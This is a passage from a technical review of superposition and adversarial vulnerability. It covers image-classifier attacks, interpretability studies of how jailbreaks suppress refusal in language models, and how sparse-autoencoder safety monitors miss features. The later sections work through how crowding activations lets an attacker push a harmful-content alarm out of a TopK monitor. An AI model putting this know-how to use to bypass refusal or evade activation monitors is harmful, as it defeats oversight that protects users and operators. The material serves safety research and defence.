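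These results do not necessarily contradict those of Gorton and Lewis, because a network's effective number of features can increase while its activations become easier for an SAE to reconstruct. Suppose one network has 100 features and activates 10 of them on each image, while another has 1,000 and activates one. If all features within each network are active equally often and equally strongly, the effective number of features is 100 for the first network and 1,000 for the second. An SAE with eight active latents can reconstruct the second network's activations perfectly, but the first's only in part. A robust network could therefore store more features in total and still be easier to reconstruct, if it used fewer of them at a time. Neither study measured the overlaps between directions in ResNet-18, which also affect interference.

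### Overlapping classes in vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues avoided SAEs by treating the classes as features. As in their toy networks, the last step scores each class $c$ by projecting the activation vector onto a direction $w_c$, which can be read directly from the weights. They trained vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens, and inserted a bottleneck, a linear layer of $d$ dimensions, just before the final scores. CIFAR-10 has ten classes ($n = 10$), so a two-dimensional bottleneck forces large overlaps, while a ten-dimensional one has room for every class.

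They then attacked the networks with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range, and computed two lists of numbers for each successful attack from a class $s$ to a class $t$. The attack profile records how far the perturbation $\delta$ pushes each class's score, estimated from the gradient $g_c$ of that score with respect to the pixels. The interference profile depends only on the overlaps:

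$$a_c = g_c \cdot \delta, \qquad r_c = w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

In one example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as predicted from the overlaps. The correlation between the two profiles, leaving out $s$ and $t$, averaged 0.89 in the narrowest bottleneck and 0.16 in the widest. It also fell with bottleneck width in two other types of network and on three other image datasets. The decline was less steep on the two datasets with 100 or more classes.

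Much of this correlation is automatic. A small change $\delta$ to the pixels moves the bottleneck's activation vector by $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the slopes of all the earlier layers. By the chain rule,

$$a_c = w_c \cdot (J\delta)$$

The two profiles are therefore projections of two vectors, $J\delta$ and $w_t - w_s$, onto the same class directions. An attack towards $t$ has to raise the score of $t$ relative to $s$, so the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors is less than 90 degrees. In a space of few dimensions, this alone makes the profiles similar.

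We can calculate how similar for two dimensions. The average absolute overlap that Stevinson and colleagues measured there, 0.61, is what ten evenly spaced directions in a plane would have. For such directions, the correlation across all ten classes is exactly $\cos\theta$. If the attack pushes in an arbitrary direction, subject only to favouring $t$ over $s$, then $\theta$ is equally likely to take any value between −90 and 90 degrees, and the average correlation is

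$$\frac{1}{\pi}\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\,d\theta = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64$$

Leaving out $s$ and $t$ hardly changes this average.

At the other extreme, an average overlap of 0.12 in ten dimensions is close to that of a regular simplex, in which every pair of directions overlaps by −1/9. In an exact simplex, $r_c = -1/9 + 1/9 = 0$ for every class other than $s$ and $t$, so the interference profile is flat and nothing can correlate with it. The table also includes rough estimates for three and five dimensions, which assume evenly spread directions.

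| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap | Measured correlation | Correlation for an arbitrary push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | About 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | About 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | None |

Attacks that used no information about the overlaps beyond which class to favour would thus still produce at least half of the correlation in the three narrower bottlenecks, and most of its decline with width. The remainder shows that PGD pushes more directly along $w_t - w_s$ than an arbitrary attack would, as a method that follows the gradient should, and as it did in the toy networks. The true baseline is probably somewhat higher, because a successful attack must raise $t$ above all the other classes, not only above $s$.

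Stevinson and colleagues found a similar effect without a bottleneck. They trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions before the final scores and increased the weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

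The number of dimensions cannot be the whole explanation. A network with nine effective dimensions had a correlation of 0.68, higher than the 0.59 of a network with a five-dimensional bottleneck. Weight decay must also have changed how the class directions were arranged or how the earlier layers responded to the attack. Stevinson and colleagues warn that common training penalties may make networks vulnerable, but for this experiment they report only the correlations, not the networks' accuracy under attack.

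### Accuracy under attack barely changes

They do report accuracy for the bottlenecks, and it is evidence against their mechanism. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the vision transformers classified correctly. The last column is for images with common defects such as blur, noise or fog.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Clean | Under attack | With common defects |
|---|---|---|---|
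| 2 | 57.6 | 11.5 | 50.2 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 12.9 | 66.5 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 74.8 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 13.8 | 77.2 |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to answer the objection that a narrow bottleneck just makes a worse network. They argue that if this were so, accuracy on defective images would fall along with accuracy under attack, but it hardly changes.

Widening the bottleneck cut the average overlap between classes to a fifth of its original size, which should have protected the networks if those overlaps made them vulnerable. But accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points, and relative to clean accuracy the networks became slightly less robust. About 20 per cent of the images that the narrowest network classified correctly survived the attack, compared with 15 per cent for the widest. No attack succeeded on the toy networks once every class had its own dimension, but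 the same change made almost no difference in the vision transformers.

The attack may have been too strong to reveal a difference between the networks, since few images were still classified correctly at any width. A smaller perturbation might separate the networks better. The experiment also changed only the last layer. The twelve transformer layers before it may hold many features in superposition, and an attack that exploits those features would work at any bottleneck width. The result is therefore compatible with interference in hidden layers as a cause, but does not support interference between classes as the main cause. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

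### Vulnerability without superposition

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved that a network can be vulnerable even if none of its features overlap. In their model, each input is noise plus a sparse combination of perpendicular feature directions $m_1, \dots, m_d$, so $n = d$. The correct label is the sign of a weighted sum of the feature strengths, with weights $c_j$ of similar size. A network with one hidden ReLU layer learns to predict the label.

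After ordinary training, many of the neurons have learned one feature each, along with a trace of all the others. Up to constant factors, such a neuron's weights are

$$u \approx m_j + \frac kd \sum_{i\neq j} c_i\, m_i$$

The second term, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, comes from gradient descent. Each training step adds the direction that correlates with the label on average over the data, which is a weighted sum of all the features. Later steps don't remove the mixture because ordinary inputs have so few active features that it hardly affects the output.

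The mixture has little effect on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make its effect much larger. Suppose $d = 4{,}096$ and $k = 20$, ignoring constants. On an ordinary input of length 1, the twenty active features have random signs, and the mixture contributes about $k/d = 0.005$ to the neuron. A perturbation of length 1 along the mixture contributes $k/\sqrt d = 0.31$, or 64 times as much. The mixture is nearly the same in every neuron, so one perturbation shifts them all. It is also nearly the same in every network trained on the data, so the attack transfers between networks.

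According to the theorems, ordinary training produces a network with almost perfect accuracy on clean inputs and almost zero accuracy on attacked ones, however much data is used. Further training on attacked inputs, called adversarial training, then makes the network robust while changing its weights only slightly. The proof simplifies training, for example by raising the biases on a fixed schedule instead of learning them. Experiments with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 agreed with the theory. Before adversarial training, the networks classified over 80 per cent of clean images correctly and no attacked ones. Afterwards, they correctly classified over 65 per cent of clean images and over 42 per cent of attacked ones, although most neurons' weights still pointed in much the same direction. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) still builds on this account, assuming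 that clean training already gives a network a large part of the robust features.

Superposition is thus not necessary for vulnerability, at least in this model. In a dense mixture, the feature directions are perpendicular, but training has tilted the readout towards all of them. This mechanism is closely related to interference, because in both the most efficient attack makes many small changes that add up on one readout. Allen-Zhu and Li chose perpendicular features to show that overlap was not responsible, but they note that their results extend to features with small overlaps, so a real network could have both problems.

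Allen-Zhu and Li found that successful perturbations were dense before adversarial training, meaning that they combined a great many features, and became sparser and more like real images afterwards. Both theories predict the extra latents that Gorton and Lewis saw under PGD, so the ResNet18 counts are harder to interpret.

### Non-robust features

The title of Gorton and Lewis's paper refers to an earlier paper by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Ilyas and colleagues argued that images contain patterns that help to predict the class but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. A network trained only for accuracy uses these non-robust features along with the robust ones, and an attack changes them. On this view, the network processes its input correctly, but the attack has changed that input in a way that people cannot see.

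The best-known evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" comes from an experiment in which researchers altered images so that a network would mistake them for another class, labelled them with that wrong class, and trained a new network on them. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified many ordinary images correctly. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

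An account based on interference has to explain this, but at first sight it predicts the opposite. If an attack makes a truck read as a car by slightly activating features of ships and suppressing features of horses, a new network trained on such images should learn to associate ships with cars. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations combine circuits that are useful in themselves. This explanation holds only if features with overlapping directions also tend to predict the same classes. The vision transformers provide some support for this, since visually similar classes such as cats and dogs had directions closer together and separately trained networks learned similar overlaps. The pattern disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on millions of images. That network was nearly perfectly accurate on CIFAR-10, and its class directions were evenly spaced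 and in a different order each time.

Dense mixtures explain the experiment more directly. The mixture is by construction the direction that correlates with the label, so a network trained on perturbations along it would learn a pattern that also holds in clean images, provided they are not too noisy. Allen-Zhu and Li conjecture that the experiment worked in a similar way.

Stevinson and colleagues question whether robustness is a property of the feature itself. They argue that the same image pattern can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for a decision, but brittle in a network where it interferes with those directions. Elimadi instead treats non-robust features and superposition as parts of one explanation, in which the network relies on non-robust features and stores them in superposition.

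### What would separate the explanations

Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can explain all the main facts about adversarial examples, including that the perturbations look like noise, that they transfer between networks and that adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret. Dense mixtures predict all three as well, so these facts do not favour superposition over dense mixtures.

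An experiment that changed the overlaps in a trained network's hidden layers, without changing its data or training, could test whether those overlaps affect robustness. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to do this. Their ResNet18 results therefore show only how an indirect measure of superposition changes when robustness changes, not the reverse. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude from the whole body of work that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unclear how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

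The image studies show that a strong attack activates more SAE latents, especially near the output, and that adversarial training changes how many features a network uses. They have not established that the number of active features causes the errors. Like the toy studies, they lack a control that activates features at random. PGD activates about 225 more latents than usual in the last stage of ResNet18, so activating 225 extra latents chosen at random, at similar strengths, would test whether that number alone makes the network fail.

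## Evidence from jailbroken language models

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, so a successful jailbreak has to change whatever inside the model leads to refusal. Suppose a later layer decides whether to refuse by projecting the activation vector onto a direction $r$ and comparing the result with a threshold. Let $h$ be the vector for a plain harmful request, $h'$ the vector for a jailbroken version, and $\Delta a_i$ the change in the strength of feature $i$ between them. If $S$ is the set of features that recognise harm or trigger refusal, the readout changes by

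$$r\cdot(h'-h) = \sum_{i\in S}\Delta a_i\,(r\cdot w_i) \;+\; \sum_{i\notin S}\Delta a_i\,(r\cdot w_i)$$

*Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) uses this kind of algebra to describe how refusal weakens when someone translates a request. The first sum measures suppression, the weakening of the safety features themselves, and the second contains any interference from other features.

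### What overload and suppression predict

An overloaded layer would have more active features in a single activation vector than on a matched prompt. Many of these features would be unrelated to the request, and their combined interference would swamp the refusal readout. Suppression would weaken the features in $S$ without requiring extra ones, so the total number of active features could stay the same or fall.

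Dense overload explains jailbreaks poorly, at least if the readout is simple. Random interference strengthens a readout as often as it weakens it, so it cannot suppress an active feature more than half the time. In the example layer of 4,096 dimensions, even 400 random active features would suppress a full-strength refusal feature on only about 5 per cent of prompts.

Normalisation is more effective because rescaling an activation vector with many active features can push those features below the threshold. But it also weakens the features that represent the subject of the request, and a jailbreak is useful only if the model can still process the request well enough to answer it. Aligned interference avoids this problem because it can lower one readout without changing most others.

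To test these predictions, researchers would have to count the active features in each token's activation vector separately, because the total over a whole prompt grows with its length even if no single vector becomes more crowded. The tokens at the end of the chat template, between the user's message and the model's answer, are good ones to use because they are the same in every prompt. Researchers should compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones of the same type and length, harmless requests in the same wrapping, and equally unusual text that contains no attack.

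Researchers could not identify the cause from counts alone. They would also have to restore the features in $S$ without changing the others, then remove the extra features without changing $S$, and see which change restores refusal. Even a clear result for suppression would apply only to the layer they tested, because interference in an earlier layer could have weakened the refusal features.

### Counting active latents

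In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) counted the latents active on jailbreak prompts. They gave 9,938 jailbreak prompts from a public collection to Llama 3.1 8B and used another language model to grade the answers. The jailbreak succeeded on 4,571 prompts and failed on 5,367. They then applied an SAE to the activation vector of the last prompt token at layer 19 of 32. The SAE has 65,536 latents for 4,096 dimensions, the same sizes as the example layer.

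Successful jailbreaks had a higher L0 than failed ones, as overload predicts. Suresh and colleagues show the two distributions but do not quantify the difference. They did not aim to compare jailbreaks with harmless prompts, and they did not match the prompts for length. Their SAE uses a linear map and a ReLU, so L0 can also rise because the activation vector's norm increases, as with the adversarial images.

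They also picked the 100 latents whose activity correlated most with success. An average successful jailbreak activated 10.2 of these, and a failed one 5.3. Picking latents this way would produce a gap of about 1.7 even if no latent had any real connection with success, assuming the same prompts were used for selection and comparison. Most of the observed gap of 4.9 is therefore probably real. But the 100 latents most correlated with failure would show a gap in the other direction, so only the L0 result is evidence about whether jailbreaks activate more latents overall.

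Unusual text also raises the count, even without an attack. Suresh and colleagues trained a small model on simple, typo-free stories and then put a typo in every word without changing the length. The number of different latents that a passage activated rose by nearly 30 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B also activated more latents when exam questions contained typos. With typos in 5 per cent of the words, its accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent. A successful jailbreak may therefore have a higher L0 simply because it is less like the text on which the model learned to refuse.

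However, Jin, Niu and Yin (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that harder or less familiar inputs activated a narrower set of dimensions, most clearly in the final layers. This can be true alongside the finding of denser activations, which came from counting SAE latents in a layer past the middle, because Jin, Niu and Yin measured how widely activity spreads over the model's own dimensions. It is therefore risky to infer overload from a single measure at a single layer.

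Suresh and colleagues then fine-tuned the attention weights before layer 19 to move the latents on successful jailbreaks towards their average values on failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46 to 7 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy on exam questions. This shows that the differences they measured are connected to refusal, but not that the extra latents caused the failures. The averages came from prompts that the model refused, so the training would have strengthened refusal latents as well as removing extra ones. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) reduced jailbreak success by up to a factor of five by inserting SAEs into models, but their result has the same ambiguity.

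### Latents that fall silent

The best-known evidence for suppression comes from Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. Their method, CC-Delta, looks for latents that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, and then reverses the change:

1. Run the model on the request alone and on the same request inside a wrapper, a fixed template such as a role-play scenario. Average each latent over the tokens of the request, which appear word for word in both prompts, and take the difference.
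2. Discard latents that change in more than 95 per cent of the pairs, which probably reflect the template's style, and keep those that a statistical test finds to shift consistently in one direction.
3. Rank the remaining latents by their median change divided by its standard deviation.
4. While the model answers a new prompt, shift the top latents by their average difference, multiplied by an adjustable strength.

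Assogba and colleagues selected the latents from 2,020 pairs, made by combining 404 requests with five jailbreak wrappers. In Llama-3.1-8B, all of the top 25 latents were weaker when the request was wrapped, and only six of them fired at all. The researchers infer that jailbreaks often suppress features of the original request instead of introducing new ones.

The ranking favours that conclusion, though. A latent's median change is zero unless it changes in at least half of the pairs. If only one of the five wrappers activates a new latent, that latent changes in about a fifth of the pairs, so its median is zero. A latent ranks high if the plain request activates it and every wrapper turns it off. The top 25 would therefore show little sign of overload if different prompts activated different unrelated features. The Llama SAE is also a TopK SAE, so its L0 could not have risen, and a latent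 can turn off because others have displaced it.

The meaning of the 25 latents is also unclear. The first tends to fire on text about free speech and assembly, but automatic descriptions link others to musicians, health drinks and Java code. On the plain requests, eleven of the first twelve latents had average strengths between 10.7 and 11.2. Such similar values could have a common cause, possibly the request's position, since a plain request starts the user's message and a wrapper usually puts other text before it. Assogba and colleagues warn against treating individual latents as explanations of the model's behaviour.

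*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides a more specific test because it examines latents selected for their connection to refusal. It reports that these latents changed more on successful jailbreaks than on those the model still refused, where they changed little. Latents for harm also changed in Gemma, mostly on the last tokens of the chat template, but they changed less in Llama. This suggests that a jailbreak can switch off refusal without hiding the harm from the model.

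CC-Delta worked better as a defence than most comparable methods. The table gives safety scores, where 100 means that a grader found nothing harmful in the answers. "Dense steering" applies the same kind of correction directly to the activation vector, without an SAE. The first three columns of scores cover twelve fixed types of jailbreak, using settings that lowered each of three measures of general usefulness by at most 10 points. The last three cover an adaptive attack, in which another language model keeps revising the prompt, using settings that lowered each measure by at most 25 points.

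| Model | Fixed: no defence | Fixed: dense steering | Fixed: CC-Delta | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: dense steering | Adaptive: CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 22.0 | 48.4 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 19.4 | 22.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 17.3 | 18.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 17.3 | 27.5 | 62.9 |

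The correction also helped against types of jailbreak that Assogba and colleagues had left out when selecting latents. It usually needed tens to hundreds of latents. Its main drawback was that the models followed ordinary instructions less well, and settings strong enough to bring safety scores to about 99 made the answers nearly unreadable.

Either suppression or interference could explain these results. Assogba and colleagues show that, for fixed settings, the whole procedure amounts to adding the same vector to every activation vector. This shifts every readout whose direction overlaps with the added vector, so it can either restore a suppressed feature or offset interference on the refusal readout.

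### A few changes restore refusal

If a jailbreak depended on hundreds of weak features acting together, correcting a handful of them might not undo it. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) looked for the smallest set of changes that makes a model refuse again. They started with 10,800 attacks of 35 kinds and kept the cases in which the model had refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. There were 225 such cases for Llama-3.1-8B.

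Their method, LOCA, takes one latent's direction $v$ and one token at a time. It replaces the jailbreak's projection onto $v$ with the projection from the plain request, and leaves the rest of the activation vector alone. To choose the next change, it estimates the effect of every possible one as

$$\text{effect} \approx (\text{slope of the mismatch along } v)\times\big(v\cdot h_{\text{plain}} - v\cdot h_{\text{jailbreak}}\big)$$

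The mismatch measures how far the model's predictions for the first word of its answer are from those it makes for the refused request. The method recalculates all the estimates after each change because one change can alter the effect of the next.

Llama needed an average of six to eight changes in its early layers, and from layer 7 onwards all the tested jailbreaks ended in refusal. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, from layer 36 onwards. Two earlier methods mostly failed even with 20 changes. Kumar and Ahuja counted an answer as a refusal if its first token matched that of the original refusal, which is a convenient but imperfect test.

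Six to eight changes could correct for a larger number of causes. Replacing the projection $v \cdot h$ corrects both the feature's own strength and any interference on it. LOCA also picks the changes with the largest effect. Just as nine well-chosen features in the example layer can have an effect that hundreds of random ones cannot, a few of these changes could outweigh many small causes.

In one case, a role-play jailbreak got Llama to answer a request about illegal weapons. Two changes at layer 11 restored refusal by strengthening a latent that fires on harmful requests and weakening one that fires on harmless requests for code. The first change fits the idea that the jailbreak suppressed the harmful-request latent. The code latent might have misfired, but the role-play presented the model as software in a special mode, so features related to code could have been correctly active. At layer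 3, the method needed five changes, mostly on punctuation marks. The last strengthened a latent for apparently harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that latent.

They also cite a 2023 finding by Zou and colleagues that the model still represented the request as harmful in 90 per cent of successful jailbreaks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that jailbreaks generally work by hiding harm from the model. The failure is more likely to be in the link between recognising harm and refusing.

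Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, took the opposite approach and strengthened features. They took 265 harmful prompts in 14 categories, found the tokens most closely related to the harm, and grouped latents that fired on those tokens in Gemma-2-2B. Amplifying the top three latents of a group often made the model's answers more harmful, most reliably in the last 12 of its 26 layers. A group built from a single harmful token worked about as well as one built from all of them. The effect was much weaker on harmless rewrites of the prompts.

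If every feature connected with harm promoted refusal, amplifying these latents should have made the model safer. Some of them presumably represent the subject matter and help the model write about it. The suppression hypothesis therefore has to specify which harm features lead to refusal. The experiment provides little evidence about overload because it involved only a few latents at a time. Das and colleagues also compared the answers only with those of the unmodified model, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm would result from amplifying three unrelated latents equally strongly.

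### Interference between unrelated concepts

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested whether overlap between unrelated features affects what a language model writes, using two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. They found pairs of SAE latents with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions, pushed the activations along one, and measured whether the model became more likely to write words connected with the other. The effect grew with the overlap, as would be expected if the features interfere, even after they controlled for similarity in meaning.

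They then tried using text instead of changing the activations directly. They collected snippets that strongly activate an overlapping but unrelated latent in both small models, and put them before prompts given to three larger models. The table shows how often words of the target type moved into the model's 30 most likely next words, with the result for random snippets in brackets.

| Target words | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 70B |
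|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 20.8% (18.2%) | 12.7% (10.7%) | 28.2% (24.5%) |
| Numbers | 31.9% (30.6%) | 29.9% (27.2%) | 8.9% (7.1%) |
| Science | 20.1% (17.9%) | 20.4% (20.2%) | 48.2% (42.2%) |

The overlapping snippets did better in all nine cases, by 2.5 percentage points on average. In the small models that supplied the snippets, they did worse than random ones in two of six cases. For several other types of word, the effect did not clearly carry over to the larger models.

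Gong and colleagues got effects about ten times as large by steering with gradients computed from individual tokens. Overlap cannot be the main reason for those effects, because they hardly depended on it and tokens of unrelated latents worked better than tokens of the target itself.

Some of the pairs may also be related, in which case part of their overlap may reflect real associations in the training text. Language models reviewed 459,229 pairs shared by the two small models and found a plausible connection in 27.7 per cent. When one of the reviewing models had to choose between a pair with high overlap and a pair with low overlap but equally similar descriptions, it judged the high-overlap pair more closely related 64.3 per cent of the time.

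The study is modest evidence that aligned interference exists in language models and that different models share some of it. An attacker would need a much larger effect than a shift of 2.5 percentage points in the likely next words, and would need it on the refusal readout, which Gong and colleagues did not examine.

### Suffixes, role-play and long prompts

Different types of jailbreak could work in different ways, and aligned interference is most plausible for optimised suffixes, the closest equivalent of adversarial images. An optimised suffix is a string of mostly meaningless tokens that a search procedure finds and an attacker adds to a request. The search can exploit any helpful overlap between features, even if a person would see no connection between them.

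*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an adversarial suffix works on more prompts if it pushes activations further away from the refusal direction, and also if it moves them further at right angles to that direction. Movement at right angles cannot change the refusal readout in the same layer, so any contribution it makes to the attack must come through other features or later layers. Interference could produce this pattern, but so could a suffix that adds ordinary content.

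*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) traces the effect of jailbreak suffixes to the flow of information from the suffix to the last tokens of the chat template. The suffix dominates the representation of those tokens, most strongly when it works on many different requests. This answers part of an earlier objection to the hypothesis, that attention might not gather the attacker's features into one vector. It does not establish whether those features interfere with the refusal readout or only displace the information about harm that attention would otherwise have brought to those tokens.

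Role-play jailbreaks are harder to explain by interference. Text about a fictional character should activate features for fiction, and a model may have learned during training that refusal is less appropriate in fiction. Those features belong to the second sum in the formula at the start of this section and lower the readout, but in that case the overlap $r\cdot w_i$ is learned rather than an accident of limited space. An experimenter would have to distinguish learned overlap from accidental interference, for example by checking whether the same features lower refusal on harmless stories, where lowering it would be correct.

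A longer prompt makes a vector more crowded only if attention collects many different features from across the prompt. Attention gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens, and the weights add up to one, so a longer prompt spreads the same total weight over more text. The studies described here did not isolate the effect of length.

Translation provides an unusual case in which the harmful meaning stays the same and the attack adds no extra text. Ahnouch and Elaachak cite measurements by Oppong and colleagues in which the refusal signal kept only a small fraction of its English strength in languages with little training data, although the model represented the meaning of the prompts similarly. Ahnouch and Elaachak distinguish three possible reasons for such a loss:

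- The refusal readout responds to features of the language itself, and a better readout would ignore them.
- The safety signal lies entirely within the directions that vary with language, so no linear readout can separate them.
- A readout could separate them, but only with such large weights that it would also amplify noise.

Their tests used mostly synthetic data. They found the third situation in the one real model they examined, a multilingual text encoder. A readout designed to cancel the effect of language exactly made the results worse on new data, while one that canceled it less exactly did not.

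## How sparse autoencoder monitors behave when too many features are active

Models often still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak succeeds, which suggests a second line of defence. An operator can read the model's activations and raise an alarm when they show signs of harm, regardless of what the model writes.

A monitor built on an SAE takes the activation vector from one layer, usually for one token at a time, and runs it through the SAE's encoder to get the latents. It raises an alarm if any of a few chosen latents, such as those that fire on text about weapons or fraud, exceeds a set level. The encoder is itself a readout, so too many active features can make the monitor raise false alarms or fail to raise an alarm when it should. Which error occurs depends on the type of encoder.

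### Three types of encoder

The three common types begin with the same linear step. Latent $j$ has an encoder direction $u_j$ and a bias $b_j$, which give the value $p_j = u_j \cdot h + b_j$. The types differ in which of these values they keep:

$$\text{ReLU:}\quad z_j = \max(0,\, p_j)$$

$$\text{JumpReLU:}\quad z_j = p_j \text{ if } p_j > \theta_j, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$\text{TopK:}\quad z_j = p_j \text{ if } p_j \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest, otherwise } 0$$

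JumpReLU learns a separate threshold $\theta_j$ for each latent. TopK keeps the $K$ largest latents, and the developer fixes $K$ before training, whereas $k$ is the number of features actually active on an input. A decoder then multiplies each latent by its own direction and sums the results to approximate $h$. The reconstruction error is the difference between $h$ and this sum.

ReLU encoders, which came first, are usually trained with a penalty on the sum of the latent values. This keeps the latents sparse but also shrinks the values of latents that should be on. Shi and colleagues explain that TopK drops this penalty and sets the number of active latents directly, while JumpReLU penalises the number of active latents instead of their values.

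### A crowded input

Suppose an SAE for the example layer of 4,096 dimensions has correctly learned all 65,536 feature directions, with one latent for each. Suppose also that an ordinary input has about 55 active features, all at full strength, and that an attacker supplies an input with 200 random features active.

When 200 features are active, the interference on an inactive feature has a typical size of $\sqrt{200}/64 = 0.22$. If a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder detects a feature when its projection exceeds 1/2, about 1.2 per cent of inactive features pass the threshold, which produces around 770 false latents alongside the 200 true ones. A monitor that watches one latent would raise a false alarm on one in 85 overloaded inputs, compared with one in 125,000 ordinary inputs. A monitor that watches 100 latents would raise at least one false alarm on about 70 per cent of overloaded inputs.

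The ReLU and JumpReLU encoders activate the same latents, because a bias of −1/2 and a threshold of 1/2 set the same cutoff, but they assign those latents different values. A false latent that barely passes gets a value near zero from ReLU and at least 1/2 from JumpReLU. With JumpReLU, the false latents together contribute more to the reconstruction along $h$ than the true ones do, and the reconstruction is about 2.3 times too long in that direction.

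A TopK encoder with $K = 55$ fails in the opposite way. The projections of active features cluster around 1 and those of inactive features around 0, so the 55 largest almost certainly all belong to active features. But the encoder leaves out the other 145 active features. If the feature that should trigger the alarm is no stronger than the other active features, the monitor misses it 73 per cent of the time. The reconstruction error contains more than half of the activation vector's squared length.

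Fixed thresholds also miss active features if the activation vector is rescaled to its usual length before reaching the SAE. Each active feature then has a projection of about 0.52, barely above the threshold. Rescaling does not affect TopK, because it leaves the order of the projections unchanged. The table gives the calculated error rates with 200 active features. With 55 active features, every rate is below 0.001 per cent.

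| Encoder | False alarm if the feature is absent | Miss if the feature is present | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU | 1.2% | 1.2% | About 970 |
| ReLU or JumpReLU, vector rescaled | Below 0.001% | 42% | About 120 |
| TopK, $K = 55$ | Below 0.001% | 73% | 55 |

An attacker who wants to hide a harmful request needs a miss, so TopK encoders and rescaled inputs are the more worrying cases.

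### A TopK example with five latents

A smaller example shows both kinds of error at once. Four latents have perpendicular directions in four dimensions, and a fifth has the direction $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. The encoder keeps the two largest projections, and latent 4 triggers the alarm.

| Latent | Ordinary input: strength | Projection | Kept? | Crowded input: strength | Projection | Kept? |
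|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | No | 1.2 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | No | 1.1 | 1.1 | No |
| 4 (alarm) | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | No | 0 | 1.25 | Yes |

On the ordinary input, the encoder finds both active features and the reconstruction is exact. The crowded input adds features 2 and 3. Features 1, 2 and 3 all overlap positively with latent 5, which now has the largest projection even though its own feature is absent. The encoder fills its two places with latent 5 and the latent for feature 2, so the alarm does not go off, even though the feature it monitors is as strong as before.

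The activation vector is $(1.0,\ 1.2,\ 1.1,\ 0.8)$, and its reconstruction is $(0.625,\ 1.825,\ 0.625,\ -0.625)$. The error accounts for 65 per cent of the vector's squared length, and nearly three-quarters of that error lies along the alarm feature's direction. The missing feature is therefore still in the activation vector, but the monitor doesn't check the error for it.

Removing latent 5 would not help, since latents 2 and 3 would then take the two places. An attacker can therefore push a feature out of a TopK encoder by activating $K$ stronger features, even if all the directions are perpendicular and so do not interfere. An encoder with a fixed threshold of 1/2 would have raised the alarm, because feature 4's projection is 0.8 on both inputs.

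### Misses that need no attack

SAEs miss features even on ordinary text, so an inactive latent is not in itself evidence of overload. One cause is absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs where the general feature is present. Training favours this because it penalises two active latents more than one.

Shi and colleagues describe an example that Chanin and colleagues found in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One latent fired on words beginning with S but not on "short", which activated a latent for that particular word instead. The information about the first letter had moved into this second latent. Deleting the second latent made the model much less likely to name the correct letter, while deleting any other latent had little effect. This effect, called absorption, can occur even when two features are at right angles, so it requires neither superposition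 nor an input with many active features.

A wide SAE can also split one general feature into several more specific latents, and a narrow SAE can merge features that often occur together. An operator who picks a single latent for "weapons" may therefore cover only some kinds of weapon. A latent may also fail to detect a feature whose direction it closely matches. In a synthetic test by Bal, which Shi and colleagues also describe, some such latents never fired when the known feature was present.

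To measure the effect of overload, an experimenter would first need to know how often the monitor misses the feature on ordinary inputs, and then attribute only the additional misses to overload.

### Why one pass loses information

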